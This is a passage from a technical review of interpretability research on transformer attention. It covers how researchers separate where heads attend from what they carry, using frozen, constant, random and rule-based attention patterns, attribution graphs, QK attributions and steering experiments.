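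Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, explicitly use the version that counts the interaction as content. They added a vector to a model's internal state at one of ten positions and asked the model which position had changed. In the heads that influenced whether the model reported a change, removing the content term lowered accuracy more than removing the routing term. Part of that difference could come from the interaction. If the added vector also draws attention to the tokens it changes, the content change is multiplied by the new, larger attention weights, which makes the content term bigger.

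Interactions can be large. Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, replaced the stored keys, the stored values or both for parts of one prompt with those from another. New keys change a head's weights and new values change its content, so four runs are enough to calculate the interaction: one with both changes, one with each change alone, and one with neither. They then predicted how much the combined change would shift the model's preference between answers. In all six of their main settings, the average error from adding the two separate effects was more than nine times that of a prediction that included the interaction.

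The interaction matters much less for small changes, because it is a product of two changes. If the toy head's weights and content had each changed by a tenth as much, routing would account for −0.15, content for −0.08 and the interaction for +0.006.

### Choosing what to freeze

The meaning of "content" depends on how many heads the experimenter freezes. Suppose a head in layer 5 attends to a different token after the prompt changes, and a head in layer 20 then reads the result. If the experimenter freezes only the later head, this counts as a change in content, although it began as a change in routing. Freezing both heads removes the change. To measure everything that depends on where heads attend, the experimenter has to freeze every layer. Partial freezing suits narrower aims, as when Kamath and colleagues froze the heads they were not altering to limit how much those heads could compensate.

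Running the altered prompt with the original prompt's attention pattern shows the effect of content alone, while running the original prompt with the altered prompt's pattern shows the effect of routing alone. Experimenters can also make up a pattern. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes such a test in two-layer attention-only models. Forcing one head to attend only to the previous token preserved 99% of the head's reduction in loss. Replacing an induction head's attention with a simple matching rule preserved only about 65%, so the rule only partly describes where that head attends.

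Both prompts should ideally have the same number of tokens, since a saved pattern is a table with a row and a column for each position. If a one-token name becomes a three-token name, every later weight is two places away from its token. The experimenter can instead match the tokens that both prompts share, but then the weights no longer sum to one.

Qiu, Yan and colleagues (2026) deal with this problem in *ICL-R*, where they compare a question preceded by worked examples with the same question alone. The examples take some of the attention, which leaves less for the question's tokens. Suppose they take half of the toy head's attention, so its three original tokens have weights of 0.25, 0.2 and 0.05. Imposing these weights on the short prompt would halve the head's output to 1.05, even though their proportions are unchanged. Doubling the weights corrects for this. Qiu and colleagues also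 add a fourth term to the formula to account for what the head reads directly from the examples, whose tokens have no counterpart in the short prompt.

Even with well-matched prompts, a frozen run combines weights and vectors that the model would not normally produce together. With old weights and new content, the toy head gives the subject a weight of 0.4 instead of the 0.1 the model would have given it. Later layers then receive an unusual vector and may produce unusual outputs, as they can after zero ablation. The problem is worst when the old pattern no longer fits the new content, for example when an induction head keeps attending to a position that now holds an unrelated word.

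Intervening on stored keys also misses changes in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues altered the position information in one layer's keys while leaving the tokens' contents alone, and compared this with reordering the prompt itself. In the first layer, the position change explained nearly all of the effect of reordering. In two later layers, most of the effect came from changes in the contents of the tokens' vectors.

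### Why attribution graphs freeze attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use frozen attention patterns to trace how a model arrives at a particular word. They first train a substitute for the model's MLP layers. It consists of features, units that usually respond to a recognisable concept, such as a name or the idea of smallness. For each prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scale, then add a correction for the substitute's errors. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

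An attribution graph describes this frozen model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error corrections and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node directly adds to another. Because the features replace the MLP layers and everything between them is linear, the connections into a feature add up to its total input. Without freezing, a feature could also change where heads attend, and its effect on another feature would depend on what else was active.

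The exact match holds only for the unaltered prompt. Ameisen and colleagues changed features and compared the results with the frozen model's predictions. The predictions were reasonably good a few layers after the change but much worse many layers after it.

Freezing also leaves out why each head attended where it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after the second "Aunt" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, but it doesn't show that the heads attended to that token because it followed the first "Aunt".

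The gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question that asks when World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the tokens of option B. It doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right, because that knowledge affected the answer by directing attention. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

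A missing connection is therefore weak evidence that a word is irrelevant. When a smaller model completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected where the heads attended.

### Tracing the attention scores

QK attributions, which Kamath and colleagues introduced a few months later, fill in part of what freezing leaves out. They explain a head's attention score before softmax. If the vector at the attending token is roughly a sum of features f, and the vector at the attended token a sum of features g, the score is approximately

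sᵢⱼ ≈ Σ Σ (Q f) · (K g) / √d

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The full formula also includes constant terms and the parts of the two vectors that the features don't capture.

One also needs to know which heads to examine, so Kamath and colleagues split each connection in the graph into the amounts that different heads carry. Across many layers, there are too many possible chains of heads to do this, so they use features from every layer and connect only neighbouring layers. As a result, effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may apply only to the prompt being studied.

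For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method recovers both steps of the induction mechanism. At the first "Sally", some heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" because features for a first name match features for a title that comes before a name. These heads mark "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because they match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

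In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carry "B" tend to attend to features that mark a correct answer, and do so more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice between options. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's answer. How the model marks 1945 as correct remains unclear, because error terms hide the relevant connections.

The clearest example of what frozen patterns conceal is a question about whether a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", or "No" if the question has "red" instead. Similar features on "banana" contribute to both answers, but different heads attend to that token. One group attends to it when the colour fits and supports "Yes", while another attends to it when the colour doesn't fit and supports "No". When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' queries,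 attention to "banana" shifted from the first group to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

QK attributions still explain scores rather than attention weights. A token with a score of 5 gets over 99% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but under 5% if the other token scores 8. The explanation for a weight may therefore lie in the features of a token that the head did not attend to, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding these features. The number of terms is also a problem, since 100 active features at each of two tokens make 10,000 pairs for a single score.

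Researchers are also trying other ways to explain where heads attend. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) make this question central to ACC++, their circuit-tracing method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) breaks the QK circuit's weights into smaller components and writes each attention score as a sum over pairs of them, so researchers can study one part of a score at a time.

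## How much depends on where heads look, and how much on what they carry?

One way to measure a model's reliance on routing is to replace its attention patterns and see what still works. The heads compute their values as usual, so they still carry information, but the experimenter decides which tokens it comes from. What the test shows depends on the replacement:

| Pattern imposed on a head | What the experiment removes |
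|---|---|
| Its average over many texts | Every effect of the text on where the head attends |
| A simple rule applied to the text | Whatever the rule leaves out |
| Its own pattern from before some change | The effect of that change on where the head attends |

The last row covers pattern freezing. A frozen pattern is still specific to the prompt it came from, so a model may do well with frozen patterns even if it would fail with constant ones.

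### Constant patterns

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested constant attention patterns in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They averaged each head's pattern over a task's training texts and used that average for every input, so the weight from position 7 to position 6, for example, was always the same. Because such a pattern refers to positions rather than words, they also moved the token that separates two sentences to a fixed place.

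To measure the effect, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the vectors from all layers. With constant patterns in every head, scores on six English tasks fell by 8% on average. Using constant patterns in only the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on the text rarely caused a major loss.

The average hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the scores for the smaller RoBERTa model, including a version with every head zeroed. The last column shows the share of normal attention's gain over zeroed heads that remained with constant patterns. These shares are approximate, especially for paraphrases, because the scores are rounded.

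| Task | Normal | Constant patterns | Heads zeroed | Benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 91% |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Judging grammaticality | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Recognising paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

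The 8% figure understates the importance of routing, because a probe can do fairly well on several of these tasks without attention. In the last task, constant patterns kept only a quarter of what the heads added. That task requires comparing two sentences, and the words that matter can be anywhere in either one. A word's part of speech depends more on its neighbours, which a constant pattern can capture. In about 90% of the averaged patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or to nearby tokens.

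Hassid and colleagues also state that no drop exceeded 20%. They presumably mean percentage points, since the grammaticality score fell by a third.

The probe makes the test more forgiving. It is trained on the altered model's vectors, so it can adapt to them, and it can use early layers, which fewer replaced heads have affected. A good score therefore shows that the model still contains the necessary information, but not that its later layers could use it.

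Predicting masked words, the task these models were originally trained on, suffered more. In the smaller versions of the three models, log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which multiplies perplexity by about 3 to 4.5. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in the task rather than to a greater need for attention. They cite ELECTRA, a model trained to detect replaced words, whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at 3.51, compared with about 2 for the others, so it had less room to get worse. The comparison doesn't rule out that predicting words needs more input-dependent routing.

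Constant patterns averaged from one task's texts worked about as well on the other tasks, so they were not tailored to each test. Models with higher normal scores lost a larger share of their performance. The losses might therefore be greater in stronger models, though six models are too few to establish a trend. A better choice of constant pattern could reduce the losses.

### Which tasks need input-dependent routing?

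Training a model with fixed attention patterns from the start shows whether it can learn a task without input-dependent routing, but an ordinary model may solve the same task in another way.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, compared ordinary transformers with two restricted versions. The first froze the Q and K matrices at their random starting values. Its attention patterns still depended on the text, because the matrices were multiplied by vectors that represented the text. The second gave each head a random pattern and used the same pattern for every input.

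| Task | Ordinary model | Untrained Q and K | Fixed random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a value in a list | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated induction steps | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

In the lookup task, the prompt lists up to 30 key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys. The right value can be anywhere in the list, and only the final key determines which one to read. Fixed attention patterns can at best bring a mixture of all the pairs to the last token, and the MLP layers then have to extract the right value from it. Accuracy with fixed patterns fell rapidly as the lists got longer.

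Addition is different because each digit is always in the same place, so a model doesn't have to search for it. Classifying sentiment doesn't require finding a particular word either, since a model can combine evidence from the whole review.

Predicting ordinary text falls in between. On Wikipedia articles, perplexity was about 16 for the ordinary model, 22 with untrained Q and K matrices, and 42 with fixed patterns. The next word can often be predicted from a general mixture of the preceding ones, but predicting names and repeated phrases requires finding a specific earlier token.

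A model whose Q and K matrices stay random can still look up values, because the rest of the model can learn to write vectors to the residual stream that match under those matrices. Dong and colleagues found a complete two-layer induction mechanism in such a model.

Success with fixed patterns is weak evidence of how an ordinary model works. A transformer trained normally might add numbers using input-dependent patterns, even though it could have learned to add without them. The failure on long lists is stronger evidence, since it suggests that an ordinary model that solves this task relies on input-dependent patterns.

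### Replacing patterns with simple rules

The answer also depends on the head. In the test Adam Scherlis described, a simple rule preserved nearly all of a previous-token head's reduction in loss, but only about 65% of an induction head's.

Under the rule for the induction head, the head attended to the first token and to any token that followed an earlier copy of the current one. This recovered 65% of the loss increase caused by ablating the head. Extending the rule to cases where the last two tokens match an earlier pair recovered another 10% of the increase. If ablation raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.5, the original rule would bring it back to 3.175 and the extended rule to 3.125.

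The rules changed only the attention pattern, so the remaining quarter must come from details of where the head attends that the rules don't capture. Both heads depend on attending to the right token, but the previous-token head could work with a constant pattern, while the induction head needs one that changes with the text.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) automated the search for rules in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They gave a language model examples of each head's attention and asked it to write a short Python program to reproduce the pattern from the text alone. For each head, they then chose the program that matched it best, which was usually one written for a different head. The average overlap between the real and predicted patterns was 69% in GPT-2 small, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.

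Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads, starting with the best-matched, raised perplexity on simple stories by as little as 16%. Scores on six question-answering benchmarks didn't fall significantly until the patterns of 30–40% of the heads had been replaced.

The benchmark result is weaker evidence than it seems, because zeroing the same heads gave almost the same scores until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Many of these heads therefore hardly mattered for the benchmarks. Perplexity separates the two interventions better. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs raised perplexity less than zeroing them at every level tested. In TinyLlama, it did so only after about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues suggest that the first heads replaced were mostly attention sinks, which are easy to imitate and can be removed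 with little extra damage.

However, giving heads the wrong kind of program was far worse than zeroing them. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had received a program from a different category. Many of these heads may normally attend to a sink and contribute almost nothing to the answer, in which case the wrong pattern would do harm by making them write information from other tokens.

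### Freezing patterns during steering

Replacing a model's attention patterns with constant patterns or rules tests whether the model needs its normal routing, while freezing the patterns tests whether a change in behaviour works through a change in routing. One way to change behaviour is to add a steering vector to the model's residual stream as it runs.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, studied vectors that affect whether a model refuses a request, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. At each new token, they froze the attention weights in every layer to those from a run without the vector. In a separate test, they froze the values instead.

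Freezing the attention weights reduced the share of responses with the intended behaviour by 8.83 percentage points on average, compared with 64.00 points for freezing the values. The reductions ranged from 3 to 15 points with frozen weights and from 47 to 96 with frozen values across the models and two sets of prompts. The experiment covered only one behaviour and one steering layer per model.

Part of the explanation is mathematical. The vector was added at every token, so suppose that it shifts every key by the same amount, c. The dot product in the attention score then becomes

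qᵢ · (kⱼ + c) = qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · c

The extra term is the same for every token j, so softmax cancels it and the attention weights don't change. *DISCO* (2025) and *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) both prove that this kind of shift can affect attention only through the queries.

There is no such cancellation in the values. If each value shifts by w, the head's weighted sum becomes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (vⱼ + w) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ + w

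because the weights sum to one. The head therefore passes on the whole of w wherever it attends. Suppose the vector raises the effect of reading each token by 2 in the toy head. Its contribution to the logit rises from 2.1 to 4.1. If the head had weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, its contribution would rise from 0.6 to 2.6, also by 2. Freezing the pattern can't remove an effect that doesn't depend on the pattern.

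In real models the cancellation is only approximate. Normalisation scales the added vector differently at each token, and many models rotate keys by an amount that depends on their position. The queries also change. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) found that steering every token in Gemma 2 2B sharply reduced tokens' attention to themselves and attention among the words of the instruction.

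Such a shift may have little effect on the model's behaviour. In an instruction-tuned version of the same model, Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the patterns caused a drop of only 3 points on one set of prompts and 6 on the other, though the two studies used different vectors.

### When steering works through routing

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found the opposite in looped transformers, which pass the vectors through the same layers several times. In one task, sentences describe how a letter passes from person to person, and the model must say who holds it after a given number of transfers. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on questions with up to four transfers, using four loops. They then kept its weights fixed and trained a linear layer to adjust the vectors between loops, so that the model could also answer questions with up to eight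 transfers.

They tested 256 questions with eight transfers, exchanging activations in 16 selected heads in the last loop:

| Version of the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0 |
| Steered | 251 |
| Unsteered, with the steered attention patterns | 248 |
| Steered, with the unsteered attention patterns | 0 |
| Only values exchanged | 0 |

Using attention patterns from an unrelated set of transfers, from the wrong loop, or in a comparison set of heads also gave no correct answers. In this task, then, the steering works almost entirely by changing where these heads attend in the last loop.

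The type of steering helps explain the difference. The linear layer changes each token's vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself, so the changes to the keys don't cancel. The task also favours routing, because the right name is already in the prompt and the model only has to find it. A model may not need to read a different token to change its general manner of responding.

Wu and colleagues also separated routing from content more directly, using pairs of prompts:

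- **In the first prompt**, the letter reaches person C, who passes it to D. The right answer is D.
- **In the second prompt**, C passes the letter to E, but the question follows a different chain that ends with B. The right answer is B.

If a head in the second run receives the attention pattern from the first, it should attend to the sentence about C and retrieve E from it. If it receives the head's whole output from the first run, that output should already contain D. Transferring the patterns produced E in 71.1% of cases, and transferring the outputs produced D in 93.8%. General damage is unlikely to explain the first result, because E is not the right answer to either question.

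The division was less complete in much smaller looped models trained to follow paths through a graph. In three of these models, giving the unsteered run the attention patterns from the steered run raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 61.6%. Giving the steered run the unsteered patterns lowered its average accuracy from 99.7% to 68.1%, still well above the unsteered run's original 39.2%. These swaps covered only the second of the two layers and only the position that produces the answer, so some of the remaining effect could involve attention patterns in the first layer or at other positions.

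### Routing and content in the same task

The importance of routing can also vary between heads that work on the same task. When Zou and colleagues added a vector at one of ten positions and asked the model which position had changed, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a change at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named.

For the gate heads, Zou and colleagues split the change in each head's output into a routing term and a content term, then subtracted one or both. The table shows how often the model still named the right position:

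| Removed from the gate heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Routing term | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
| Content term | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 49.8% | 2.6% |

Content mattered more than routing in all three models, though the content term includes the interaction. Freezing the patterns would have removed both the routing term and the interaction, and might have done more damage than removing the routing term alone. That difference is probably smallest in Llama, where the attention weights changed least.

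In the router heads, changing the routing was enough to change the answer. Zou and colleagues added the vector at one position but forced these heads to attend only to the token just after a different one. Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the results were:

| Model's answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position the heads were made to read | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
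| The position that had really changed | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
| Another position | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| No change | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

The heads were made to read a position where no vector had been added, so they can't have picked up a direct sign of the change there. More likely, the tokens at each position already carry information about which position it is, and the router heads select a position by attending to it. The gate heads have to carry evidence that something has changed, which isn't there until the vector is added.

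The weaker result in Gemma suggests that other heads also help the model choose a position. Forcing all of a head's attention onto one token is an extreme intervention, so it shows that these heads can determine the answer through routing, but not that their normal, less concentrated patterns have as much influence.
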